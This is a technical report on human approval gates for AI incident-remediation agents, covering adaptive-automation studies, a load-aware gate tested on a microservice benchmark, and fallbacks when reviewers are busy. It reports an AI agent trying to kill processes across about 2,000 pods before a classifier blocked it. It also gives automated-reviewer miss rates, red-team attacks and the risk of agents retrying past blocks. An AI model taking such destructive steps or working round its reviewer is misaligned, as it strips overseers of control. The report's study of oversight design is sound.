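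*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested an adaptive system on 12 student air traffic controllers who were finishing three years of training. Software estimated the students' mental workload from their brain activity, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). Each student handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios, one with the adaptation on and one with it off, in random order. When the adaptation was on and the estimate passed a personal threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alarms, hid aircraft that wouldn't enter the student's sector, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling, and used a more striking animation to warn of possible collisions.

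The students worked faster with the adaptation on (p = 0.045). The EEG estimate of their workload during heavy traffic was also lower (p = 0.04), but the drop in self-reported workload wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.068). With 12 people and p-values this close to 0.05, the evidence is weak. The trial also didn't include a condition with the four changes permanently on, so the students may have worked faster because the altered screen was better, in which case adapting it to their workload added nothing.

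The alarm filter is the closest of these changes to an adaptive approval gate, because it keeps less important matters from a busy person. Aricò and colleagues tested it only together with the other three, and they measured speed rather than whether students missed anything that a hidden alarm would have shown them. The other changes affect how much help the controller gets but leave the decisions to the controller, whereas an approval gate that skips a request takes that decision away from the engineer. None of these trials tested whether sending people fewer requests under load improves their decisions on the rest.

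An on-call engineer is also unlikely to wear an EEG cap. Aricò and colleagues describe systems that instead adapt when a critical event occurs or when the operator's performance drops. The first approach corresponds to counting open incidents, which is easy but assumes that every incident is demanding. A gate could track performance through planted proposals, but one per shift would be far too few to detect a lapse while it is happening.

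### Frequent switching and too little work

Automation that switches too often can itself become a burden. Aricò and colleagues averaged the workload signal over 30 seconds. They chose this period with controllers and other specialists so that the screen would respond to real changes without switching too often. Another air traffic system, described below, could switch only once every five minutes. Neither trial compared different intervals, so they don't show which is best or how much frequent switching burdens controllers.

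An approval gate has a particular reason to switch settings slowly, because an engineer who doesn't know the current setting can't tell why no request has arrived. The agent may have done nothing, the gate may have classified the repair as safe, or it may have withheld the request because the engineer was too busy. If the gate sent fewer requests whenever four or more reviews were waiting, a queue that moved between three and four would change the setting with every request. The gate could instead start sending fewer requests at four and return to normal only when the queue falls to one, and it could display the current setting next to the requests.

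Too little work also causes problems. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, studied 14 professional controllers who supervised a highly automated simulation of Munich airport. Conflicts between aircraft were rare, and the controllers mostly watched. Each controller completed one 45-minute scenario with the automation fixed at its highest level and another in which the system could give work back. Every five minutes, if EEG readings showed low vigilance, the system gave the controller some traffic tasks, highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at and asked questions about the traffic.

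The controllers' average vigilance score rose from 0.42 with fixed automation to 0.51 with the adaptive version, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1 (p = 0.0023). They spent 39% of the time with low vigilance under the adaptive version, compared with 60% under fixed automation (p = 0.002). These differences are clearer than those in the student trial, but the EEG score both triggered the change in automation and served as the main measure of success. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that eye-tracking, performance and the controllers' own ratings also supported the adaptive version. They didn't test a fixed lower level of automation, which might have kept the controllers just as alert.

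Some systems increase people's workload as well as reduce it. *SAHRTA* (2020), a design for teams of people and robots, gives people an extra tracking task when they have too little to do and reduces their load when they have too much. Its estimates of the participants' workload moved in the intended direction in both conditions. The gate in the opening example is similar, since it requires more approvals in the free hour and fewer in the busy one.

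On a quiet shift, a gate could therefore send the engineer some repairs that would normally run without approval. But extra approvals may not keep an engineer as alert as the tasks that Di Flumeri and colleagues gave back to controllers, because the controllers had to direct aircraft as well as check the automation. A closer equivalent would be to let the engineer diagnose and repair a minor fault by hand, and hide the agent's proposal until they have chosen a repair.

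## A gate learned from incident records, tested on a microservice system

Dai and colleagues designed their approval gate for software repairs, which makes it a closer match to this report's subject than drug alerts or radar screens. On-call load is one of the gate's inputs. They compared it with a fixed gate on Train Ticket, a ticket-booking application made up of many small services. Researchers often use Train Ticket in place of a company's real system.

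### How the agent reaches a decision

For each incident, the agent can run a repair, escalate, wait for more evidence or do nothing. Dai and colleagues treat this choice as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions that earn a reward while keeping some cost below a limit. The reward is a successful repair. The cost is a false remediation, meaning a repair that fails or makes the incident worse:

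`maximise repair success, subject to false remediation rate ≤ ε`

They set ε, the safety budget, to 0.10. Training turns the limit into a price, λ:

`score = success − λ × (false remediation rate − ε)`

While the rate is above the budget, λ rises and bad repairs cost more. When the rate is below the budget, λ falls.

After dropping every repair that exceeds one of its three risk limits, the agent ranks the rest by how well they fit the eight most similar past incidents. A gate then decides whether the best one runs or goes to the engineer. The gate is a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

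`value of escalating = σ(w_0 + w_1 × load + w_2 × criticality + w_3 × severity + w_4 × confidence + w_5 × centrality)`

Severity describes the incident, confidence refers to the diagnosis, and centrality measures how well connected the affected service is. The agent runs the repair if the expected value of doing so exceeds the value of escalating.

In the payment-service incident described earlier, confidence was 0.72, criticality was high and on-call load was 0.45, where 1 presumably means fully occupied. The rejected restart had the best fit, at 0.80, but could have spread the failure to six other services. Draining connections had a blast radius of 0.21, an irreversibility of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.31. The gate estimated the value of escalating at 0.38, lower than that of draining, so the agent drained the connections without approval.

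A high-criticality repair therefore ran without human approval, though the fixed gate would have escalated it. That may well have been the right decision. The incident was over in 52 seconds, while Google typically allows an engineer 5 minutes just to respond. If an unrepaired payment fault costs $500 a minute, the invented figure used earlier, a 5-minute wait costs $2,500. If reviewers catch half of bad repairs, review is worth that wait only when the expected loss from running the repair unreviewed exceeds $5,000.

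But the case provides little evidence about adapting to load, because the limit on irreversibility stopped the restart before the gate had any part in the decision. Dai and colleagues don't say what the gate would have done with an idle engineer or a fully occupied one. A single success also isn't enough to estimate how often such repairs go wrong.

### The test system and its simulated operators

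Dai and colleagues used Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately causes faults, to create 1,664 incidents across 41 services. They produced five decision records per incident, 8,320 in total, to stand in for a company's history. Simulated operators made the decisions, and a quarter of their choices were random so that the records would include poor actions as well as good ones.

The incidents cover 11 types of fault, which Dai and colleagues describe as aligned with RCAEval. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for diagnosis methods with 735 failures and also 11 fault types, but only six types appear in both lists. The new test leaves out all five of RCAEval's code bugs, such as a missing function call or a wrong return value. Restarting a service or draining its connections rarely fixes a bug in its code, so these faults would have tested whether the agent recognises that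 none of its 12 repairs will work and escalates.

The main test also gave the agent the true root cause of each incident, which a real agent has to work out. When Pham and colleagues tried several diagnosis methods on resource and network faults in Train Ticket, one called TraceRCA ranked the faulty service first in 66% of cases. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of wrong diagnoses by replacing the root cause with a random one. With 10% of diagnoses wrong, the agent's success rate fell from 0.786 to 0.771 and its false remediation rate rose from 0.112 to 0.128. A standard runbook with the same errors did worse, with a success rate of 0.742 and a false remediation rate of 0.206. With 30% wrong, the agent's success rate fell to 0.748 and its false remediation rate rose to 0.151. That is 0.039 higher than with correct diagnoses, more than three times the difference between the fixed and adaptive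 gates in the main test.

### The adaptive gate against the fixed one

The table gives averages over five training runs. Recovery times appear to be in seconds. The last two rows come from a separate comparison in which Dai and colleagues adjusted both gates to escalate about 34% of the time.

| Method | Success | False remediation rate | Escalation rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% | 138 |
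| Language model without risk checks | 0.724 | 0.214 | 0% | 154 |
| Learned policy with one overall safety limit (CPO) | 0.776 | 0.132 | 28.4% | 131 |
| Fixed gate | 0.779 | 0.124 | 43.8% | 136 |
| Adaptive gate | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% | 126 |
| Fixed gate, matched | 0.768 | 0.141 | 34.6% | 139 |
| Adaptive gate, matched | 0.784 | 0.114 | 34.5% | 128 |

In the main test, the adaptive gate did better on every measure while escalating 17% less. The differences in success and false remediation are small. The 0.7-point difference in success amounts to fewer than 12 incidents, since there were 1,664 in total and some were used for training. The difference in false remediation is clearly larger than the variation between training runs, but the difference in success is only slightly larger.

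Whether the adaptive gate let fewer bad repairs through depends on the denominator of the false remediation rate. The next table converts the rates into bad repairs per 1,000 incidents in two ways. The second assumes the agent repairs every incident it doesn't escalate, although it sometimes waits or does nothing.

| Gate | Bad repairs, if the rate is a share of all incidents | Bad repairs, if the rate is a share of automated repairs |
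|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 124 | 70 |
| Adaptive | 112 | 71 |
| Fixed, matched | 141 | 92 |
| Adaptive, matched | 114 | 75 |

If the rate is a share of automated repairs, the two gates in the main test let through almost the same number of bad repairs, and the adaptive gate has a lower rate only because it runs more repairs.

The results for CPO fit this reading better. When Dai and colleagues raised CPO's escalation rate from 28.4% to 34.3% for the matched comparison, its false remediation rate rose from 0.132 to 0.138. If the rate were a share of all incidents, it should have fallen because fewer repairs ran automatically, whereas a share of automated repairs can rise if most of the newly escalated repairs would have been harmless. A second learned policy showed the same pattern, though both changes are small enough to be chance.

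The matched comparison avoids this problem because both gates escalate equally often. The adaptive gate let through 27 fewer bad repairs per 1,000 incidents on one reading and about 17 fewer on the other. This supports the claim that it chooses its escalations better than a fixed threshold, at least in simulation.

The comparison with the fixed gate doesn't show that load caused the improvement. The fixed gate replaces the whole five-input model with one threshold, so any of the five inputs could be responsible. Confidence in the diagnosis is an obvious candidate, since escalating doubtful diagnoses would help however busy the engineer was.

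### What happens as load rises

Dai and colleagues say the adaptive gate is distinctive because it escalates less under load. Its escalation rate fell from 27.8% to 2.8% when load rose from 0.5 to 0.8. They describe the fixed gate as hardly responding, but its rate fell from 37.1% to 7.2%, a larger drop in percentage points, so most of the decline happens without an adaptive threshold. The adaptive gate's rate was 9.3 points lower than the fixed gate's at a load of 0.5 and 4.4 points lower at 0.8.

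Something else in the agent or the test must cause it. The incidents at high load may have been easier, or the limits on risk may loosen as load rises, since Dai and colleagues describe the limit in the payment case as depending on the current state. The second possibility is worth checking because the limits appear to cause most escalations. When Dai and colleagues removed them, the escalation rate fell from 36.5% to 3.8%, and false remediation rose to 0.201. If the limits loosen when engineers are busy, riskier repairs run at those times under either gate.

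The agent may also wait more often at high load. It doesn't necessarily repair the incidents it doesn't escalate, so the 2.8% could mean that nearly all repairs run without human review or that many faults stay unrepaired.

Dai and colleagues don't report false remediation by load, which is needed to tell whether escalating less is safe. Their tests of different safety budgets allow a crude estimate. False remediation was 0.078 when the agent escalated 48.2% of the time, 0.112 at 36.5% and 0.162 at 18.4%. Extending that trend to an escalation rate of 2.8% gives about 0.20, which is worse than the runbook's 0.183. This estimate may be too high, because changing the budget also changes which repairs the agent prefers. But it is consistent with the overall average of 0.112. If a tenth of incidents happened at that load, a rate of 0.20 there and 0.102 elsewhere would give the same average.

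The adaptive gate escalates less than the fixed one at both of these loads. To move checks to quieter hours, as the better adaptive gate in the opening example does, it would have to escalate more than the fixed gate when engineers are free. The matched comparison comes closest to testing this because it keeps the total number of escalations the same, but it doesn't show when they happened.

### What the records could teach the gate

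The gate takes load as an input, but its training labels don't account for the value of a reviewer's time. Unlike the queue rule of Saketos and colleagues, the gate has no such value to relate to load.

The simulated operators couldn't have taught the gate to spare busy engineers either, because they did the opposite. Their probability of escalating was proportional to:

`load × (1 − confidence in the diagnosis)`

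The gate escalates less as load rises, although it would escalate more if it copied the operators. The way the operators selected cases may explain this.

The gate learns only from actions that ran. Suppose half of all diagnoses have a confidence of 0.9, and repairs based on them fail 5% of the time. The other half have a confidence of 0.3, and repairs based on them fail 30% of the time. If every repair ran, 17.5% would fail at any load. Suppose also that operators escalate with a probability of load × (1 − confidence). At a load of 0.2, they escalate 2% of the confident cases and 14% of the doubtful ones, and 16.7% of the repairs that run fail. At a load of 0.8, they escalate 8% of the confident cases and 56% of the doubtful ones, and 13.1% of the repairs that run fail. Repairs at high load look safer in the records because operators escalate more of the doubtful ones instead of running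 them.

The gate also takes confidence as an input, so it could correct for this if its formula described the relationship well. Correcting for it would be harder with real records, because an engineer may hold back a repair for a reason the log won't contain, such as a colleague's mention of a planned migration.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty from his work with a company that made small loans. Its records showed repayment outcomes only for loans that an officer had approved. D'Amour could therefore check cases where the software was stricter than the officers, but not those where it would have approved a loan that an officer refused. An approval gate has the same problem with incidents that past operators escalated but the new gate would handle automatically. If such incidents make up 10% of the records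 and the gate's known failures make up another 8%, its true failure rate could be between 8% and 18%.

Dai and colleagues could avoid this uncertainty because they created the faults themselves. They could cause the same fault twice, run the repair one time and escalate the other, and train the gate on the difference in outcomes.

A learning program can also overestimate how well an action works when the records contain few examples of it. Dai and colleagues counter this with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the records hardly support. False remediation rose to 0.141 without conservative Q-learning and to 0.158 without the ranking by similar incidents. Replacing the adaptive gate with the fixed one raised it less, to 0.124, although these versions may also have escalated at different rates.

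### How well the safety budget holds

Dai and colleagues say their method gives explicit control over the expected false remediation rate, but the rate exceeded the budget at the two strictest settings. It was 0.112 with a budget of 0.10 and 0.078 with a budget of 0.05. With a budget of 0.20, it was 0.162, below the limit. Tightening the budget reduces false remediation and increases escalations, but the resulting rate doesn't match the budget. Extrapolating linearly from the two strictest settings suggests that a team wanting a rate of 0.05 would have to set a budget of about 0.01.

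Other methods that learn from fixed records have the same weakness, often to a greater degree. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight existing methods on eight simulated movement tasks with a strict cost limit. Each method exceeded the limit on at least two tasks. One that uses a cost multiplier like λ exceeded it on seven, reaching 30 times the limit on one of them. The paper's new method stayed within the limit on all eight tasks.

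An overshoot of 12% is mild by that standard, but it still matters if a team has promised a maximum rate. Such a team should choose its budget by measuring the result on incidents the agent hasn't trained on.

### The missing reviewer

No human reviewer took part in the test. Yet the success figures include incidents that a person resolved after an escalation, so they depend on how well the simulation assumes people do. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, separates the two contributions:

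`overall success = share handled by the agent × agent's success + share escalated × people's success`

*READY or Not* warns that changing the gate can change how often people succeed, because a more selective gate may send them harder cases. The few cases that an adaptive gate sends at high load also reach an engineer who has little time for them.

Small changes in how often engineers resolve escalated incidents would alter the conclusions. The adaptive gate escalates 36.5% of incidents, and its success rate is 2.5 points above the runbook's. That advantage would disappear if engineers resolved 7 percentage points fewer of the escalated incidents than the simulation assumes. Its lead over the fixed gate would disappear with a drop of only 2 points, if the adaptive gate's escalations were harder and nothing changed for the fixed gate. If engineers' success rate fell equally under both gates,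 the adaptive gate's lead over the fixed gate would grow, because it escalates fewer incidents.

The recovery times also look too short to include a realistic human response. If engineers took Google's 5 minutes to respond to each escalation, the adaptive gate's escalations would add an average of 110 seconds per incident, leaving 16 of the 126 seconds for all diagnosis and repair. For the fixed gate, 5 of the 136 seconds would remain. The simulated engineers must therefore have responded much faster.

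If the human approvers responded instantly in the test, adding 5 minutes to every escalation would raise average recovery time to about 236 seconds for the adaptive gate and 267 seconds for the fixed one. The runbook never escalates, so its average would stay at 138 seconds. A realistic delay would then favour the adaptive gate over the fixed one, but Dai and colleagues could no longer claim that their method recovers faster than the runbook.

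Experiments in this field often leave people out. *ARBITER* (2026) describes an agent that repairs services running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Every plan in its experiments needed approval, but the test software approved any plan that passed the automatic checks. This keeps an experiment repeatable, but it can't show what an engineer would have noticed or missed.

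### Tests that would isolate the effect of load

Dai and colleagues could answer several of these questions without recruiting anyone. They could compare the two gates at matched escalation rates in a table showing, for each level of on-call load, how many incidents the agent repaired, escalated, left waiting or ignored, and how many repairs were bad. If the adaptive gate escalated more than the fixed one at low load and let through no more bad repairs overall, it would be moving oversight to times when people can provide it.

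Retraining the gate without load, while keeping the other four inputs, would show whether load itself helps. If the results stayed the same at a matched escalation rate, the improvement would have come from criticality, severity, confidence or centrality. The gate could also be retrained with a penalty for each review in the training labels, using newly generated records in which the operators' decisions don't depend on load. If escalation still fell as sharply, the cause would have to be the risk limits or the test incidents.

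Testing whether engineers make better decisions under such a gate requires a trial with people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model. In the study, 20 people supervised a four-legged robot that explored an outdoor area and sometimes got stuck. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, much as an on-call engineer has other work during an incident. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with alerts from a learned policy. The learned policy, which also uses conservative Q-learning, requests help when the robot is unlikely to recover alone and a person is likely to improve matters.

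It reduced the average number of alerts from 17.0 under the fixed rules to 10.7, while the area explored rose from 596 to 678 square metres. The share of alerts that led to a useful intervention rose from 47% to 63%. Participants rated their own workload at 39.5 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 43.8 under the fixed rules and 51.5 with no alerts.

These results from real people show that fewer requests can accompany better work. They don't show that adapting to load helps, because the policy responds to the robot's situation, not to how busy the person is. Jiang and colleagues also didn't match the number of alerts, so either better timing or fewer interruptions could explain the improvement. Most participants were novices. A robot that fails to request help usually stays stuck, whereas a remediation agent that skips an approval may run a harmful repair.

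A similar trial could give on-call engineers injected faults in a test system, along with a second task that keeps them busy for part of each session. Each engineer would work with a fixed gate, the adaptive gate, and the adaptive gate without the load input, all set to escalate equally often. Researchers would plant harmful repairs, then count how many the engineers catch and how many run in the test system without reaching them. The trial should assign gates to whole sessions rather than single incidents, because an early escalation can delay or tire the engineer for later incidents.

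## What happens to an action when no reviewer is free

Dai and colleagues don't say what happened to the incidents that their gate didn't escalate under high load. A team that builds its own gate has to decide in advance whether an action that nobody is free to review will run, wait or go to someone else.

### Moving a review or skipping it

A gate can send fewer requests to a busy on-call engineer by changing who reviews an action or when. For example, it can send the request to a second engineer or hold it until the first has finished with an incident. It can also use on-call load to decide whether an action needs review at all, so that a restart that needs approval on a quiet afternoon runs without it during an outage.

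Postponing a review or giving it to someone else means the action still gets checked, but it delays the action or takes up another person's time. Skipping the review makes sense when the action could do little damage, or when the engineer would have approved it without reading it.

The main objection to skipping approval is that load peaks during outages, when a wrong action does the most harm. The system has less spare capacity then, and the diagnosis may be less certain. If approval rules relax under load, anyone who can inflate the number of requests can also weaken those rules.

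The usual argument against waiting for a reviewer is that delay also costs money and a rushed approval may catch little, as with the testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The earlier hypothetical payment-database restart shows when this argument holds. Running the restart without review has an expected loss of $120,000, while the existing fault costs $500 a minute. The table excludes the cost of the fault after a reviewer rejects a bad repair.

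| What happens to the restart | Expected loss from a bad repair | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs at once, unseen | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| The busy engineer approves or rejects it within a minute, catching 13.6% of bad repairs | $103,700 | $500 | $104,200 |
| The secondary engineer decides after 20 minutes, catching 50% | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| It waits an hour for the primary engineer, who catches 50% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
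| Nobody does anything for eight hours | $0 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

The reply is a valid objection to rushed approval, which saves only about $16,000 compared with no review, but not to calling the secondary reviewer, which saves $50,000. Reviewing a cache flush on the same service isn't worth even a one-minute wait. This supports skipping reviews of actions with a small expected loss and moving the other reviews to another reviewer.

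For the internal tool's database, every figure is 50 times smaller, so the ranking stays the same. But calling the secondary instead of waiting an hour saves only $400, rather than $20,000, and few teams would wake someone at night for $400.

### The options and their failure signs

The secondary engineer or the owner of the affected service is the obvious person to call. Wentworth (2026), chief marketing officer of the on-call software company incident.io, describes in *Escalation policy limitations* how its software handles this. When nobody is on call at one level of the escalation policy, the software moves to the next level where someone is, without waiting for the configured delay. That saves minutes but can bypass the only person who knows the database. Policies also go out of date, so the software may page an engineer who has changed teams.

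A team can spot these problems by counting how often the person who receives a request has to pass it on. A large outage may also occupy both engineers, so the gate should check the secondary's load before sending them a request. Some people on the rota may lack the authority to approve one. If Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent doesn't have permission for a command, it can use the credentials of a person with the administrator role. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* notes that standard users see the request with its buttons disabled.

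Holding the action has fewer drawbacks, but the gate needs a rule for unanswered requests. In AWS's API, a paused agent resumes when it receives a decision, which *ApprovalAction* defines as either approved or rejected. Neither value covers a request that no one has answered. Each request should have a time limit because the diagnosis can become outdated. When the limit passes, the gate should cancel the action and have the agent diagnose the fault again.

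*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes failing closed, a default in which an action runs only if every control that applies to it gives a positive answer. An action still waiting for a reviewer when the time runs out therefore does not run, because running it would turn every hold into a delayed approval. Failing closed also covers an outage of the chat tool that carries the approval requests.

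Holds are failing if the agent keeps resubmitting the same expired request, or if an engineer approves a dozen held requests within a minute of closing an incident. Requests that nobody answers are worse. Wentworth cites a survey by NeuBird, which sells an operations agent, in which 44% of organisations had an outage in the past year linked to suppressed or ignored alerts.

Tallam also lists alternatives to allowing or denying an action, including narrowing the agent's permissions and modifying the action. Under load, a gate could narrow the permissions until the agent can take only reversible actions. AWS already has a mechanism that could do this. Its agent gets temporary credentials for each approved action, which Takayama explains cover only that operation and its resources, however broad the agent's role is.

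The system could modify the action by applying a repair to a few servers first. In an AWS sample project for releasing new software, the agent moves a release from 1% of traffic to 10%, 50% and 100%. It reverses the release if the service gets worse, and a person approves only the final step. While the engineer is busy, a repair could likewise start on 1% of the servers, then wait for approval before going further. That works for a memory leak in a web server but not for a database with a single main copy.

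If the agent may take only reversible actions while no reviewer is free, repeated repairs are a warning sign. If it clears the same cache every 20 minutes, the fault is still there, and the repairs may be hiding it from the people who could fix it. A failed rollback is more serious because it means the action was wrongly rated as reversible.

The system can combine related requests before sending them to the engineer. Wentworth gives the example of a slow message queue that delays the services behind it and causes errors on the website. Monitoring raises three alerts, each of which can page a different team. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the AWS team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, avoids duplicate tickets. Before an agent escalates a problem to another team, it tries to create an entry in a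 shared record. This succeeds only if no entry exists for that problem, so ten agents that notice the same incident file one ticket.

Grouping approvals is riskier than grouping tickets. One click might approve nine harmless web server restarts and one database restart, and all ten could be based on the same wrong diagnosis. The request should list every target, and the gate should remove from the group any action that would have needed its own review. If engineers approve groups of ten as fast as single requests, they are probably not reading the list.

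The last resort is to leave the fault alone, though the agent can keep investigating. In Somarouthu's example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had ruled out competing explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and replied with one sentence. That team's agents have read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of their tool calls only read information. This is one incident that the team chose to publish, but it suggests that investigating is a good use of the time an action spends waiting, since a finished diagnosis should shorten the review.

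Leaving the fault alone suits minor, stable problems, but it is the wrong choice if the error rate climbs while the request waits or if the service is using up its allowed downtime. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends that people practice manual procedures that work without the agents. It also warns against storing those procedures in a system that depends on the agents, because engineers would lose access to them when the agents fail.

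### An automated reviewer as a substitute

Language models can also take over some of the reviews. Anthropic's auto mode has the best-documented design. Commands that only read information run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else goes to a language model, called the classifier, for review.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together.

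| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces blocked harmless actions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents 9 of just 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

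If every shift had the invented mix of 114 harmless and 6 harmful repairs, the two stages together would miss about one harmful repair per shift and block a harmless one every second shift. The fast filter alone would miss only 0.4 harmful repairs per shift but hold up about 10 harmless ones. A team could use the fast filter alone when an engineer is free to review what it holds, and add the slower check when nobody is. But the error rates come from coding work and may be quite different for repairs.

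In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it applied the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to the new one. The same error could occur in operations if an engineer approves a restart of one service and the automated reviewer treats that as approval to restart the next.

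The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool output because attackers can hide instructions there. Both choices cause difficulties for repairs. When an agent responds to an alarm, the classifier may have no user request to compare its commands with. Anthropic tested a version that received only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A written runbook could serve as the missing request.

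The classifier wouldn't have information about the state of the system either, but Anthropic's later work suggests a solution. After Apollo Research, a safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with artificial cases, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For repairs, the equivalent facts would be current traffic, unfinished writes and spare capacity, taken directly from monitoring so that the agent can't distort them.

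When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and returns the decision to the human. If no user is present, the process ends instead. An automated reviewer therefore reduces the number of requests to humans but still needs one of the other fallbacks.

The limits may also be too generous for repairs. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that made up to three would get at least one through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier tends to judge similar commands alike, but an agent looking for another route will try different commands. On a critical service, handing over after the first refusal would be safer.

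Auto mode has stopped at least one serious operations mistake. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, but the classifier blocked the commands. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally still makes sense, given the poor results that Yang and colleagues found on operations work. For critical services, a team can let an automated reviewer reject bad proposals before they reach an engineer, but not approve any.

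### A table for load and criticality

The table below combines these options into a proposed starting point, based on the arguments above. Nobody has tested it as a whole. "Reversible" means that the team has recently tested the rollback.

| | Less critical service | Critical service |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer free | Run reversible actions. The engineer reviews the rest. | The engineer reviews everything except reversible actions with a small blast radius. |
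| Engineer busy | Run reversible actions that an automated reviewer passes. Hold the rest with an expiry time. | Send requests to the secondary or the service owner, grouped by cause. |
| Nobody free | As above, but tell the next shift what is waiting. | Run reversible actions on a few servers. Call in another engineer for the rest. |

Under these rules, an irreversible action never runs without human review, however high the load. Load affects who reviews an action, how long the action waits and which reversible actions run without review. If nobody is free and a critical service is failing, the gate pages more people instead of skipping review. Somebody loses a night's sleep when this happens, so a team that often reaches this point needs a larger rota.

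A few kinds of action should wait for a person however long the queue is:

- deleting data, backups or whole resources
- changing anyone's access rights, including the agent's own
- sending data or credentials outside the organisation, or making them public
- turning off logging or monitoring, or skipping a safety check that has just failed
- acting on a target that the agent has guessed, such as the job whose name looks closest to the one in the request
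- any irreversible change to a critical service.

Microsoft's agent, like AWS's, refuses to delete resources, so a person has to delete them with the ordinary tools. AWS's agent also refuses to change permission boundaries, which limit what an account's roles can do, so that it can't alter the controls that constrain it. Microsoft blocks every command for Key Vault, its store for passwords and keys. However, Microsoft lists assigning access roles among the commands its agent can run, and the agent asks for approval of such commands only in Review mode. A team that uses Autonomous mode should therefore withhold the permission to assign roles from the agent.

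### What current products do

AWS and Microsoft use fixed permissions to decide whether a repair needs approval. The on-call products from incident.io and PagerDuty take some account of people's availability, but they use that information to choose whom to call.

| Product | How it decides | Use of reviewer load |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Every change needs approval, and some operations are unavailable | None |
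| Azure SRE Agent | The team chooses a mode and grants permissions | None |
| Claude Code auto mode | A classifier checks each action | None, though repeated refusals return control to the user |
| incident.io | Routes alerts by service, priority and rota | Only whether someone is on call and answers |
| PagerDuty | Passes an unanswered alert to the next person on a list | Only whether someone is on call and answers |

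An on-call engineer may not have time to review an action. An engineer with two open incidents still counts as available, and may acknowledge a new page within seconds to stop the phone ringing.

In early December 2026, AWS introduced staged repair plans, which let operators complete manual steps between stages, stop the plan and roll back its changes. AWS says the agent checks that each action is safe before running it, then confirms that the problem is gone. The breaks between stages are natural points for an engineer to leave a repair and return to it later.

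Another change affects how much reaches people. In late November, AWS introduced notification policies, which filter what the agent sends to services such as Slack and PagerDuty by priority, source and the result of its first assessment. Since 2 December, according to AWS, a team that coordinates several others can also filter the investigations it receives from those teams' agents. These filters could remove a lot of noise, but someone has to change them by hand, so they don't respond to load.

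AWS also wants customers to depend less on approvals. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on Greenlight, a service that AWS released as a preview on 1 December. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them. AWS presents this as a way to avoid delays from waiting for people. Such a proof would suit the list of forbidden actions above, because "never delete a backup" is easy to state exactly. It helps less with a restart that is safe at one moment and harmful at the next, unless someone has written a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

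AWS has published a pipeline for faults that need a code change. In it, the AWS operations agent passes a repair plan to a coding agent, which writes the fix and submits it for review. The fix is deployed once a person approves it. That approval is the only human step, so the finished fix waits if no reviewer is free.

AWS comes closest to using business criticality in its advice on changing the agents themselves. It recommends classifying each change by technical scope and business impact, and choosing approvers accordingly. An approval gate for repairs could route requests the same way.

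Microsoft's agent has a ReadOnly mode as well as the Review and Autonomous modes described earlier, and can create a work item instead of making a repair. Microsoft illustrates Review mode with a memory alert at 3:47 in the morning. The agent acknowledges the page, investigates, finds that a restart helped last time and posts a request for approval. The restart happens only after the engineer clicks Approve, although Microsoft introduces the example by saying that the agent "handles everything while you sleep". If the engineer is asleep, the agent has already acknowledged the page, but the service is still running out of memory. A team using Review mode should make sure that an unanswered request triggers a new page.

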